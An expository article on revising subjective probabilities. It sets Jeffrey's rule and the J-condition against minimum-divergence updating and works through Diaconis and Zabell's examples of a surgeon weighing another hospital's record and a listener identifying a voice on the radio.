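# Mechanical and introspective probability updating: Jeffrey's rule and minimum-divergence methods

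## Revising a probability by judgement or by formula

Probability updating is the revision of a person's degrees of belief in response to new information. The textbook account has a single rule, Bayes' rule, under which a person who becomes certain that an event E has happened replaces each old probability with the old probability given E. But people often learn things without becoming certain of them, and some of what they learn concerns events they had not thought about.

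A person can respond to such news in two ways. One is to judge by introspection what he or she now believes and build the new probabilities from those judgements. The other is to write the news as a mathematical condition and use a formula to pick, from all the probability distributions that meet the condition, the one closest to the old distribution. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell drew this contrast in 1982 and called the use of the formula mechanical updating. The two methods give the same answer on many problems but differ on others, usually because of an unstated assumption.

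### Degrees of belief

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something. In betting terms, someone whose probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7 regards 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains. Two people with different experience may have different probabilities without either being wrong.

Their numbers do have to be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if it doesn't. They will spend $1.20 and get back exactly one dollar whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Richard Jeffrey, the American philosopher after whom the main rule below is named,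 equates coherence with immunity to Dutch books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats coherence and a rule of conditioning as the two halves of the formal apparatus of Bayesian thinking.

Coherence allows many different assignments of probability. A person who gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.8 may give "A and B" anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Coherence also applies only to opinions held at the same moment, so someone could hold very different sets of probabilities on Monday and Tuesday and be coherent on both days. Something more is needed to connect the two sets. From here on, P stands for the probabilities before the change of mind (the prior) and P* for those after it (the posterior).

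Conditioning is the usual connection. Its definition is

P*(A) = P(A and E) / P(E)

for every event A. Probabilists write the right-hand side as P(A | E) and read it "the probability of A given E". For an illustration, take an example that Diaconis and Zabell (1983), in *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule*, mention in passing, the news that a murderer was a woman, and put some numbers on it. A detective wonders about the murderer's sex and about the weapon, and starts with these probabilities:

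| | Woman (E) | Man (not E) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison (A) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Another weapon | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

"Woman" and "man" here form a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If the detective becomes certain that the murderer was a woman, the "Man" column drops out, and the probability of poison rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

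The division is only arithmetic, but adopting its result as one's new opinion takes a further judgement. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti read P(A | E) as the rate a person now considers fair for a bet on A that takes effect only if E occurs. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher, had already warned that this rate need not match what the person will think on actually learning E, since the knowledge might, for psychological reasons, upset their whole system of beliefs. Jeffrey states that conditioning on E gives the right posterior if and only if the person becomes certain of E, so that P*(E) = 1, and the probability of every A given E stays the same, so that P*(A | E) = P(A | E).

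The detective can easily fail to meet the latter requirement. If the proof that the murderer was a woman is a signed confession describing a stabbing, the detective is now certain of E, but it would be absurd to put the probability of poison at 0.75.

### When conditioning has nothing to work on

Diaconis and Zabell distinguish two situations in which Bayes' rule cannot be applied. In the first, which they call probable knowledge, the news changes the probability of E without making E certain. For example, the detective learns that the murderer was likely to have been a woman, so no column of the table can be struck out. In the second, unanticipated knowledge, E does occur, but the person never thought about E beforehand and so never assigned the values of P(E) and P(A and E) that the formula needs.

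Jeffrey regarded probable knowledge as the normal condition of human beings. People recognise a friend's handwriting, or a familiar food by its smell, and end up pretty sure without being certain. Jeffrey objected to handling such cases by conditioning on whatever did become certain, because many propositions may have newly reached probability one, and conditioning on different ones gives different posteriors. Conditioning on the conjunction of them all does not solve the problem, in Jeffrey's view, because the propositions a person can formulate leave out too much of what changed the person's mind.

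A committed Bayesian can always enlarge the set of possibilities instead, so that the arrival of the news is itself an event ("the laboratory sends a report in these words"), then assign probabilities over the larger set and condition in the ordinary way. This works in principle for both kinds of trouble, but in practice the person has to judge, after the report has arrived, how probable it would have seemed beforehand.

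### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's own proposal keeps the original possibilities and lowers the demand on the evidence. Let E1, ..., En be a partition, each member of which had some positive probability to begin with. The new experience leads the person to new probabilities P*(E1), ..., P*(En), and none of them needs to be 1. Jeffrey's rule then fixes the probability of every other event:

P*(A) = P(A | E1) P*(E1) + ... + P(A | En) P*(En).

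Philosophers also call Jeffrey's rule Jeffrey conditioning or probability kinematics. It calculates an event's new probability as a weighted average of its old conditional probabilities, with the new probabilities of the partition's members as weights. If the detective is now 80 per cent sure that the murderer was a woman, the new probability of poison is 0.75 × 0.8 + (0.1/0.6) × 0.2, or about 0.63, where 0.75 and 0.1/0.6 are the old probabilities of poison given a woman and given a man. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one member of the partition gets probability 1.

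The rule depends on a judgement that Diaconis and Zabell call the J-condition and Jeffrey calls rigidity:

P*(A | Ei) = P(A | Ei) for every event A and every i.

The experience changed how likely each member of the partition is, but not how likely anything else is given that member. Poison is as likely as it was before given that the murderer was a woman, and also given that the murderer was a man.

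The proof that the rule follows is short. Exactly one of the Ei is true, so the probability of A is the sum of the probabilities of "A and Ei":

P*(A) = P*(A and E1) + ... + P*(A and En).

By the definition of conditional probability, each term P*(A and Ei) equals P*(A | Ei) P*(Ei). Under the J-condition, P(A | Ei) can replace P*(A | Ei), and summing the terms gives Jeffrey's rule. The rule also implies the J-condition, because when it is applied to the event "A and Ej", every term but one is zero. This leaves P*(A and Ej) = P(A | Ej) P*(Ej), and dividing by P*(Ej) gives the J-condition. So anyone who accepts the new values P*(Ei) and the J-condition must accept the rule or be incoherent, and anyone who rejects the J-condition should not use the rule. The proof does not use the concepts of distance, information or minimal change.

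Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probability of every possibility inside Ei by the same factor, P*(Ei)/P(Ei). In the detective's table, both entries for a woman double, to 0.6 and 0.2, and both entries for a man shrink to a third, to about 0.03 and 0.17. The proportions within each column do not change.

The usefulness of Jeffrey's rule depends mostly on the choice of partition. Jeffrey points out that a fine enough partition always satisfies the J-condition trivially. If each Ei is a complete description of what happened, then A is either true or false given Ei, so its conditional probability is 1 or 0 both before and after the update. But a person who has to supply a new probability for every complete description is starting from scratch, so the rule saves work only when a coarser partition will do. *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) shows that for any P and P* that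 allow the same outcomes, there is a coarsest partition on which the rule holds, found by grouping outcomes with the same ratio of new to old probability. Calculating those ratios requires P*, so the result doesn't help someone who is still looking for it.

### The closest distribution

The other approach begins with a constraint, a condition that the posterior has to satisfy. "The probability of E is 0.8" is a constraint, and so is "the average is 5". Usually a great many distributions meet it. Let Q stand for any one of them. To choose among the candidates one needs a measure of how far each Q lies from the prior P, and the most popular measure is the I-divergence, which also goes by the names Kullback–Leibler divergence and relative entropy:

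I(Q,P) = sum over all possibilities x of Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) ).

One takes the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability for each possibility, then averages these logarithms with the new probabilities as weights. The result is zero when Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if any possibility with zero probability under P has positive probability under Q.

I-divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it is not symmetric. For example, the detective's probabilities for the murderer's sex alone move from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, I(Q,P) is 0.8 log 2 + 0.2 log(1/3), or about 0.335, while I(P,Q), which uses the old probabilities as weights, is about 0.382. A person who wants the "closest" distribution therefore has to choose a direction, and the evidence does not determine which one.

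The I-projection is the distribution Q that meets the constraints and makes I(Q,P) as small as possible. The Hungarian mathematician Imre Csiszár chose the word to suggest the projection of a point onto a plane. In the detective's case, the distribution from Jeffrey's rule makes a woman 80 per cent likely and has an I-divergence of 0.335 from the prior over the four cells of the table. A rival that also makes a woman 80 per cent likely puts 0.5 on a woman with poison, 0.3 on a woman with another weapon, 0.05 on a man with poison and 0.15 on a man with another weapon. Its divergence is higher, at 0.370, because it changes the proportions inside the columns.

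Diaconis and Zabell use a theorem of Csiszár's to show that when the constraints fix the probabilities of a list of events, exactly one I-projection exists as long as some distribution satisfying them has finite divergence from the prior. If no distribution satisfies the constraints, the new opinions were already incoherent.

Alternatives to I-divergence include the variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any one event, and the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of their probabilities. Csiszár gathered these and many others into one family, the f-divergences, each defined by a convex function f. When the constraint fixes the probabilities on a single partition, the common members of the family all lead to Jeffrey's rule, so the choice among them can look unimportant.

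### What each method takes for granted

Both users start with a prior P and new values P*(Ei) on a partition. The introspective user checks the J-condition by asking whether the old probabilities conditional on each Ei still hold. Diaconis and Zabell describe this as an internal or psychological condition and add, "Mathematics has nothing to offer here." The mechanical user instead chooses a measure of closeness and adopts the distribution closest to P among those with the new values. Diaconis and Zabell call this procedure mechanical because it "does not attempt to quantify one's new degrees of belief via introspection".

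The introspective route assumes that the person has new opinions about the partition, precise enough to write down as numbers, and that the partition captures everything the experience affected. The J-condition must hold for every event A, but in practice a person thinks of a few events, finds no reason for a change, and assumes the condition holds for the rest. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, adds that the condition can fail for ordinary reasons, as when a change in one belief gives a person grounds to revise a conditional belief. Bradley concludes that conditioning methods are tools in an "art of judgment" and that it is a mistake to treat them as valid rules of inference.

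A person who updates mechanically assumes that the constraint captures everything relevant in the news, that whatever it leaves open should change as little as possible, and that the chosen divergence, taken in the chosen direction, is the right measure of change. This method still depends on a judgement about conditional probabilities. The mechanical user derives the J-condition instead of assuming it as the introspective user does, but the result is only as well justified as the assumption that the constraint was complete.

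Suppose the confession is now smudged and unsigned, so the murderer is only 80 per cent likely to be a woman, but it still describes a stabbing. The introspective detective notices that poison has become less likely whichever sex the murderer was, sees that the J-condition fails, and switches to a finer partition that includes the weapon. A mechanical detective who enters only P*(E) = 0.8 gets 0.63 for poison, up from 0.4. The mechanical detective could add a constraint about the weapon, but to know that one was missing, he or she would have to compare the output with a fresh opinion about poison, which is the introspection the method does without.

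One advantage of the formula is that it applies more widely. Jeffrey's rule works only when the new information gives probabilities on a partition. Minimum divergence also gives an answer for overlapping events, averages and other constraints, and two people with the same prior and the same constraint will get the same answer. The main dispute is over how much that answer is worth. Jeffrey holds that coherence already justifies conditioning and Jeffrey's rule wherever their conditions hold, and that nothing justifies them where those conditions fail. In his view the closeness theorems add no justification and show only that the measures of closeness are adequate so far. He does grant minimum-change principles some interest, because they suggest rules for cases with no useful partition. Diaconis and Zabell are more sceptical. Different measures can disagree once there is more than one partition,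 so they urge "considerable caution" towards any claim that maximum entropy, the I-divergence method under another name, is the only correct way to revise a probability.

### Origins

The two approaches developed separately. In the first of three papers on probability published in the *Philosophical Magazine* in 1851, the Oxford astronomer William Fishburn Donkin argued that if new information changes the probabilities of some hypotheses and has no other bearing on the rest, the rest keep their old ratios to one another. Diaconis and Zabell credit Donkin with partly anticipating Jeffrey. In an essay that appeared in 1931, Ramsey objected that the economist John Maynard Keynes's theory allowed only for things known for certain, although a person who thinks he perceives or remembers something, without being sure, has some ground for believing it. Jeffrey proposed his rule in a Princeton doctoral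 thesis of 1957 and made it widely known in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Minimum-divergence methods came from statistics and physics. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced their measure in 1951, and Kullback built a method of statistical inference on minimising it. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution of greatest entropy that fits the known averages, which is the I-projection of a prior that treats all possibilities alike. Sherry May and William Harper applied minimum-change principles to Jeffrey's problem in 1976, and in 1980 P. M. Williams argued that minimum information is the general principle and that Bayesian conditioning is an instance of it. In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981), van Fraassen called Williams's case persuasive and insightful, then challenged it with the story of a soldier, Judy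 Benjamin, who learns only a conditional probability.

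## Three operations and a report from another hospital

Diaconis and Zabell open their 1982 paper with a medical problem. A hospital is about to try a new surgical procedure on three patients, and a doctor there has opinions about how the operations will go. With 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the eight possible outcomes are 000, 001, 010, 100, 011, 101, 110 and 111. Then a colleague mentions that another hospital has performed the procedure 100 times, with 80 successes.

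The news is relevant, but 80 successes at another hospital rule out none of the eight outcomes, so the doctor can't condition on it. Diaconis and Zabell classify it as unanticipated knowledge.

Diaconis and Zabell give no numbers, so suppose the doctor assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of zero, one, two and three successes, and thinks the order of successes and failures makes no difference, a judgement statisticians call exchangeability. Then 000 and 111 each have probability 1/4, the six mixed outcomes each have probability 1/12, and the first operation has an even chance of success.

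Diaconis and Zabell discuss four responses to the news, out of many that they think possible.

### Starting again

The doctor can ignore the old numbers and reassess all eight outcomes. This complete reassessment is always available, because it requires only that the doctor can put numbers on present opinions. Diaconis and Zabell treat the other three responses as special cases of it, each useful under its own assumptions.

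The drawback of complete reassessment is that it gives the doctor little help. Eight outcomes need seven separate judgements (the eighth follows, because the total must be 1), and ten operations would need 1,023. The procedure also doesn't tie the new probabilities to the old ones. If the doctor misjudges one outcome, the others won't reveal the mistake as long as the total is 1.

### Conditioning after the fact

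The doctor could instead enlarge the set of possibilities to include the news, a method Diaconis and Zabell call retrospective conditioning. Each possibility now pairs one of the eight outcomes with one of the 101 totals the other hospital might have recorded, making 808 in all. The doctor assigns probabilities to these as if the colleague had not yet spoken, then keeps only the eight with a total of 80.

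Diaconis and Zabell warn that assigning such probabilities in hindsight can be extremely difficult, and cite experiments in support. They add that the method saves no work even in principle. The new probability of A, P*(A), is P(A and E) divided by P(E), where E is the news. The doctor therefore has to assess P(A and E) for every A of interest, which is equivalent to assessing P*(A) directly.

The doctor also has to decide what E is. The doctor heard about the 80 successes from a colleague rather than observing them, and colleagues may be more likely to pass on good records than bad ones. A doctor who suspects this should treat the remark as weaker evidence than the total itself, and needs more probabilities to work out how much weaker.

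### Treating all 103 operations alike

The doctor can get most of these missing numbers by judging that the three future operations and the 100 past ones are exchangeable, meaning that neither the hospital nor the order of the operations affects the probabilities. By de Finetti's theorem, anyone who would extend this judgement to any number of operations must reason as if the procedure had a fixed but unknown success rate, with a probability distribution over that rate.

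If the doctor begins by thinking all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely, the prior for three operations is the one above, with 1/4 on each number of successes. With this prior, after s successes in n operations, the next one succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). After the colleague's news, the first operation has probability 81/102 of success. If it succeeds, the second has probability 82/103, and if that succeeds too, the third has probability 83/104. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 0.505 for three successes. The same method gives 0.383 for two successes, 0.103 for one and 0.010 for none.

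The judgement also yields the probabilities that the retrospective doctor had to guess, which few people could produce by introspection. A total of exactly 80 had a probability of about 1 in 50 if all three operations were going to succeed, and about 1 in 2,600 if all three were going to fail.

However, the doctor's opinions about three operations do not determine the distribution over rates. A doctor who thought the true rate was either about 21 per cent or about 79 per cent, with even chances, would also start with 1/4 on each number of successes. After a report of 80 successes in 100, this doctor would end up close to the first, with probabilities of 0.009, 0.106, 0.394 and 0.491 for zero to three successes. After a report of 50, the uniform prior would lead to 0.13, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.13, while the doctor with two candidate rates would stay at 1/4 each, because 50 successes favour neither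 rate.

Diaconis and Zabell themselves object that the two hospitals may be very different, with very different patients. Under full exchangeability, an operation at the other hospital is exactly as informative as one at the doctor's own.

De Finetti had already considered such comparisons. *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) quotes him as saying that exchangeability "can only be considered as a limiting case" of the analogy between events. His weaker condition, partial exchangeability, applies to replicates of trials of different types (*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, 2024). Here it means that the order of operations within each hospital makes no difference, but the doctor keeps track of which hospital each result came from. The two hospitals then have separate unknown success rates, and how strongly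 the doctor links them determines how much one hospital's record bears on the other's. Diaconis (2023) returns to this work and to de Finetti's treatment of approximate exchangeability in *Approximate exchangeability and de Finetti priors in 2022*.

In a simple version, the doctor gives an even chance that the hospitals share a single rate and an even chance that their rates are independent, with a uniform prior on each rate. Every total from 0 to 100 was equally likely under both hypotheses, so hearing "80" leaves the even chances as they were. The new probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes are the averages of the prior and the fully exchangeable result, or about 0.13, 0.18, 0.32 and 0.38. The first operation has a 0.65 probability of success.

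Three failures still have a probability of 0.13 because the doctor has considered only two possibilities, that the hospitals are identical or that they are unrelated. Someone who thinks they are similar but not identical would want a lower figure, and would need either a fuller model of how the two rates are related or a direct judgement to get it.

### Jeffrey's rule on the number of successes

In the fourth response, the doctor groups the eight outcomes by number of successes into E0, E1, E2 and E3, and directly judges only the probabilities of these four groups. After considering how similar the two hospitals are, a doctor who half trusts the comparison might choose 0.05, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.35. Jeffrey's rule then divides each group's probability among its outcomes in their old proportions, which are equal here.

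| Successes | Outcomes | Before the news | All 103 exchangeable | Doctor's assessment | Each outcome, by Jeffrey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | 0.25 | 0.103 | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | 0.25 | 0.383 | 0.40 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 111 | 0.25 | 0.505 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The first operation succeeds in one of the three outcomes in E1, two of the three in E2, and the only one in E3. Its new probability of success is 0.20/3 + (2 × 0.40)/3 + 0.35, or about 0.68. Full exchangeability gave about 0.79.

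In this example, a single judgement, that order is still irrelevant, is enough to establish the J-condition. Checking it directly for all 256 events formed by the eight outcomes looks impractical. The colleague said nothing about the order of the next three results, so a doctor who thought order irrelevant before the news has no reason to think otherwise after it.

Exchangeability before and after the news means that 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely both times, so each has probability 1/3 given one success. The same holds for the three outcomes with two successes, and the other two groups contain only one outcome each. For any event A, the probability of A given Ei is therefore the share of Ei's outcomes that belong to A, both before and after, so the J-condition holds. Conversely, if the prior is exchangeable and the J-condition holds, Jeffrey's rule gives 001, 010 and 100 a third of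 P*(E1) each, and the posterior is exchangeable too. For a doctor with an exchangeable prior, accepting the J-condition on this partition is equivalent to keeping order irrelevant.

The partition therefore rests on a reason the doctor can state and other people can dispute. Suppose the colleague adds that 35 of the first 50 operations succeeded and 45 of the last 50. The total is still 80, but surgeons apparently improve with practice. If just one of the three operations is going to succeed, the doctor should now think it more likely to be the third than the first. The J-condition fails because the number of successes no longer captures everything the doctor has learned. Keeping the old partition would ignore the improvement, while separating all the outcomes would again require the seven judgements of complete reassessment.

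Both the fully exchangeable answer and the one based on partial exchangeability satisfy the J-condition. A doctor who enters 0.010, 0.103, 0.383 and 0.505 into Jeffrey's rule gets exactly the fully exchangeable answer. The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 therefore comes entirely from differences in the four probabilities assigned to the partition, which Jeffrey's rule takes as given.

Minimum divergence doesn't supply them either, because someone must first turn "80 out of 100 elsewhere" into a constraint on the eight outcomes. One obvious way is to require an average of 2.4 successes in three operations. The I-projection then gives zero, one, two and three successes probabilities of about 0.045, 0.106, 0.252 and 0.596, which makes three failures more than four times as likely as full exchangeability does. The constraint includes the average but not the number of operations behind it, so four successes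 out of five would have led to the same answer.

### What a larger space can represent

Jeffrey's rule and retrospective conditioning look like rivals, but Diaconis and Zabell prove a result that connects them. They say that P* can be obtained from P by conditioning if there is some larger space of possibilities, with its own probabilities Q, in which every original outcome keeps its old probability and some event E has the property that conditioning on E gives every outcome its new probability. Their Theorem 2.1 states that such a space exists if and only if there is a constant B, at least 1, such that

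P*(x) ≤ B × P(x) for every outcome x.

One half of the proof follows from the fact that the old probability of x can't be smaller than the probability of "x and E", which equals Q(E) times P*(x). Dividing by Q(E) gives the inequality with B = 1/Q(E). So learning E can't multiply the probability of any outcome by more than 1/Q(E).

For the other half, the prior can be written as a mixture with weight 1/B on P* and the remaining weight on another distribution R. The inequality guarantees that R has no negative entries. Suppose a biased coin lands heads with probability 1/B, and the outcome follows P* after heads and R after tails. Before the toss, the outcomes have their prior probabilities, and conditioning on heads gives P*.

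The doctor's largest increase is for two successes, from 0.25 to 0.40, so B can be 1.6. The coin then lands heads with probability 0.625, and R gives 0.583, 0.333, 0 and 0.083 to zero, one, two and three successes. So the doctor's revision is ordinary conditioning in a larger space. But nobody would have given a 62.5 per cent chance to hearing of exactly 80 successes in 100 operations at another hospital. Any larger B also works, and B = 1,000 gives the added event a probability of 0.001. The theorem puts almost no constraint on the probability of the news. The construction also requires P*, so a doctor who wants to use retrospective conditioning to find P* still has to make the same difficult judgements as before.

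Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, points out that with finitely many outcomes the inequality requires only that anything with positive probability afterwards had positive probability beforehand. A doctor who became gloomier on hearing of the 80 successes would also meet this requirement. Huttegger treats the added event as a formal idealisation that the person need not be able to put into words, and the existence of a larger space as at best a necessary condition for a change of opinion to count as rational learning.

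Huttegger also proves the stronger result that a larger space can represent all the possible revisions of a person's opinions together if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors. A doctor who would become more hopeful whatever total the colleague named fails that condition.

The original inequality can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose a hospital manager's prior for the number of emergency admissions tonight, which has no fixed upper limit, is a Poisson distribution with mean 1. This is a standard model for counts of rare events, and its probabilities fall extremely fast for large counts. After some news, the manager adopts a geometric distribution with the same mean, in which each count is half as likely as the one before. The probability of ten admissions rises about 4,800-fold, and the factor grows without limit for larger counts. No B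 is therefore large enough to satisfy the inequality, so conditioning on an event in a larger space could not have produced the change. A change from the geometric to the Poisson raises no probability by a factor of more than about 1.5, so conditioning can produce it. Diaconis and Zabell state more generally that any Poisson distribution can come from any geometric one by conditioning, but never the reverse.

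### A formula for the four numbers

Caprio and Gong (2023), in *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics*, borrow the surgery example for a version of Jeffrey's rule that does without the doctor's assessment. They call their method mechanical, though in a different sense from Diaconis and Zabell, whose mechanical updater takes the new probabilities on the partition as given. Caprio and Gong's formula produces them:

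new probability of Ei = β × P(Ei) + (1 − β) × (relative frequency of Ei in the data).

The user chooses the weight β, which controls how strongly the prior resists the data. Jeffrey's rule then does the rest.

Caprio and Gong assume that each operation has an independent 80 per cent chance of success. In groups of three operations, the frequencies of three, two, one and no successes are then 0.512, 0.384, 0.096 and 0.008. They treat the colleague's remark as equivalent to 1,000 observations in these proportions and set β at 1/1,000. For the doctor who started with a probability of one quarter for each number of successes, the result differs from these frequencies only in the fourth decimal place, and the first operation has a 0.80 probability of success. Caprio and Gong also mention treating the three operations as a random sample from the other hospital's 100, which gives about 0.508, 0.391,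 0.094 and 0.007.

The figure of 1,000 is hard to defend. The colleague described 100 operations, enough for 33 groups of three, and setting β at 1/33 would nearly double the probability of three failures, from 0.008 to 0.015. A report of 8 successes in 10 would have given the same frequencies as 80 in 100, so the strength of the evidence enters only through β. The doctor therefore has to decide how far to trust the comparison when choosing β.

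Caprio and Gong argue that not enlarging the space reduces computation and spares users from having to extend their opinions to the new possibilities. For people who can't settle on a single prior, they extend the method to a set of priors. They grant that a trained medical expert may choose different, possibly better, numbers. But they prove that, as data accumulate and β shrinks to zero, the probabilities on the partition converge to the true ones for the process that generates the data. In the surgery example, that process is the other hospital's, and the doctor's difficulty was that they didn't know how closely it resembles the one at their own hospital.

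## A voice recognised with some doubt

In the surgery example, the colleague put the news into words, so the doctor could in principle treat those words as an event. Diaconis and Zabell also describe a case in which the news is a sound. A listener is about to hear one of two recordings of Shakespeare on the radio. The reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, both English actors, and the listener gives each a probability of 1/2. After hearing the recording, the listener thinks it fairly likely, but not certain, that the reader was Olivier.

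Suppose the listener now gives Olivier a probability of 0.8. The obvious partition is Olivier or Gielgud, and Jeffrey's rule uses the change to update the probabilities of other propositions. In Jeffrey's version of the story, the listener is 90 per cent sure of Gielgud, and the question is whether the man reading had loved the actress Vivien Leigh. The listener thought this very likely if the man was Olivier, who had married her, and unlikely if he was Gielgud. The sound of the voice does not affect either judgement, so the J-condition holds. If the two conditional probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the probability that the man loved Leigh falls from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.14.

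### Conditioning on a list of vocal features

A defender of ordinary conditioning might say that the listener did become certain of something, namely that the voice had certain features. Let F be a full description of them, including pitch, vowels and pace. By Bayes' rule, the new odds on Olivier are the old odds multiplied by P(F | Olivier)/P(F | Gielgud). The old odds were even, so reaching a probability of 0.8 requires a ratio of 4. Before the broadcast, then, the listener should have thought F four times as probable if the speaker was Olivier as if he was Gielgud.

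Hardly any listener has such an opinion. The only way to get the figure of 4 is to work backwards from the 0.8, so the list of features does nothing to produce the new probability. Diaconis and Zabell say that the listener recognises the voice directly, after unconsciously combining the sensations, and that demanding a list would be "a logician's parody of a complex psychological process". Jeffrey rightly accepts that definite features of the sound caused the change. But the listener can't describe them, and wouldn't recognise the immensely long sentence describing them if somebody else wrote it.

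This argument is about what people can do, so it has exceptions. A phonetician who had measured many recordings of both actors might well have probabilities for a list of vocal features, and could condition on those features. Everyone else starts the calculation from their new probability that the voice is Olivier's.

### A cloth seen by candlelight

Skyrms recalls in *Coherence* that Jeffrey's own example was the colour of a cloth that someone sees by candlelight. The person forms an opinion about the colour but cannot say what in the cloth's appearance led to it. The main difference from the radio example is that there may be more than two candidate colours, which makes the partition harder to choose.

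Suppose the person starts out thinking the cloth is equally likely to be green, blue or violet, and after looking at it assigns these colours probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The person also wants to know whether the cloth will match some curtains. The probability of a match is 0.1 if the cloth is green, 0.8 if it is blue and 0.3 if it is violet. Before the look, the overall probability of a match was 0.4, and Jeffrey's rule lowers it to 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.33.

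Now suppose the person uses only two possibilities, "green" and "not green", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Jeffrey's rule keeps the old proportions within "not green", so blue and violet get 0.2 each and the chance of a match is 0.28. But the look also helped the person tell blue from violet, and this partition leaves that information out. A partition has to separate every pair of possibilities whose relative odds the experience changed.

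### A recording that crackles

In the radio example, the experience may have affected more than the listener's beliefs about who is reading. Diaconis and Zabell (1983) mention that the quality of the recording might be a clue to its date or manufacture, in which case the J-condition fails.

To see by how much, suppose the listener also wonders whether the recording is old. Before the broadcast, the probability of "old" was 0.6 given Olivier and 0.3 given Gielgud, which made it 0.45 overall. With Olivier at 0.8, Jeffrey's rule gives

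0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.54.

The I-projection also gives 0.54, since on a single partition it always agrees with Jeffrey's rule.

But the listener heard crackle as well as a voice, and now thinks the recording is old with probability 0.9 if the reader was Olivier and 0.7 if it was Gielgud. The probability of "old" is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86. The listener can repair the calculation by using a partition with four members:

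| | Before | After, by the two-member partition | After, by the listener's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivier, old | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Olivier, recent | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Gielgud, old | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Gielgud, recent | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The repair takes three judgements instead of the one needed with the smaller partition. The listener must also make sure that the 0.8 reflects the crackle. Suppose that 60 per cent of old recordings crackle and 10 per cent of recent ones, whoever is reading. Olivier's recordings are more often old, so crackle is more likely if he is reading, and by itself it raises his probability from 0.5 to about 0.62. A listener who judged the voice alone and then dealt separately with the age of the recording would miss this effect.

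Nothing in the mechanical calculation shows that 0.54 is wrong. The distribution behind it is coherent and meets the constraint. Its I-divergence from the prior is 0.193, compared with 0.442 for the listener's real opinion, so the wrong answer is much better by the formula's standard. The other common measures of closeness wouldn't reveal the mistake either.

However, the introspective method doesn't catch this mistake automatically. A listener who uses Jeffrey's rule and never thinks about the age of the recording also arrives at 0.54, and checking the J-condition only against the question about Vivien Leigh wouldn't reveal the mistake. The advantage of introspection is that it includes a step where the listener can catch the mistake by asking directly how probable "old" now seems, if that question comes to mind.

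Even four members may be too few. If the crackle suggests one kind of disc over another, a listener who cares about that would have to divide the old recordings further.

### The coarsest partition that works

A person who has both the old probabilities P and the new probabilities P* can find the partition needed for Jeffrey's rule by grouping outcomes with the same ratio P*(x)/P(x). Diaconis and Zabell's Theorem 2.2 establishes that if P and P* give positive probability to the same outcomes, Jeffrey's rule holds on this partition and on no coarser one.

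If the rule holds on a partition, it has multiplied all the outcomes in any one member by the same factor, so each member lies inside one of the groups. This makes the groups at least as coarse as any partition that works. It remains to show that the groups work themselves. Let G be the group with ratio r. Then P*(x) = r P(x) for each x in G, and adding these up gives P*(G) = r P(G). Dividing one equation by the other gives

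P*(x)/P*(G) = P(x)/P(G),

which means that the probability of x given G has not changed. The J-condition therefore holds.

Diaconis and Zabell take the theorem from the statistical theory of sufficiency. A partition is sufficient for two distributions if working out which of them produced an outcome requires knowing only which member of the partition the outcome fell in. Checking the J-condition means checking that the partition is sufficient for P and P*. The coarsest sufficient partition is called minimal.

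For the listener who heard crackle, the four ratios are 2.4, 0.4, 0.93 and 0.17. They all differ, so the listener needed all four members of the partition. On a clean recording that changed only the odds on the readers, the ratios would be 1.6 for both Olivier entries and 0.4 for both Gielgud entries, and two members would be enough.

Jeffrey's rule can therefore describe any change of opinion between distributions with common support, including some that conditioning in a larger space cannot, such as the hospital manager's move from a Poisson distribution to a geometric one. There, the ratio of new to old probability is the same for one admission and for two, but every other number has its own ratio. The coarsest partition the rule can use merges only those two counts, so using the rule would have saved the manager almost no work.

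Because the rule can describe any such change, it can also describe foolish ones. Suppose a second listener thinks the reader is equally likely to be Olivier or Gielgud, and tomorrow equally likely to be rainy or dry, with no connection between the two. After the broadcast this listener is 80 per cent sure, for no reason, that it will rain if the reader was Olivier and stay dry if it was Gielgud. The four combinations each had probability 0.25. "Olivier and rain" and "Gielgud and dry" now have 0.4 each, and the other two have 0.1 each. Jeffrey's rule holds exactly on the partition that groups the first two combinations together and the other two together.

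Finding a partition after the fact does not show whether the change in probabilities was reasonable. Jeffrey's rule constrains a person when they name the partition first, assess its new probabilities and accept whatever follows for other events. Naming "Olivier or Gielgud" in advance commits the listener to 0.54 for "old", and the direct judgement of 0.86 shows that this partition was the wrong choice.

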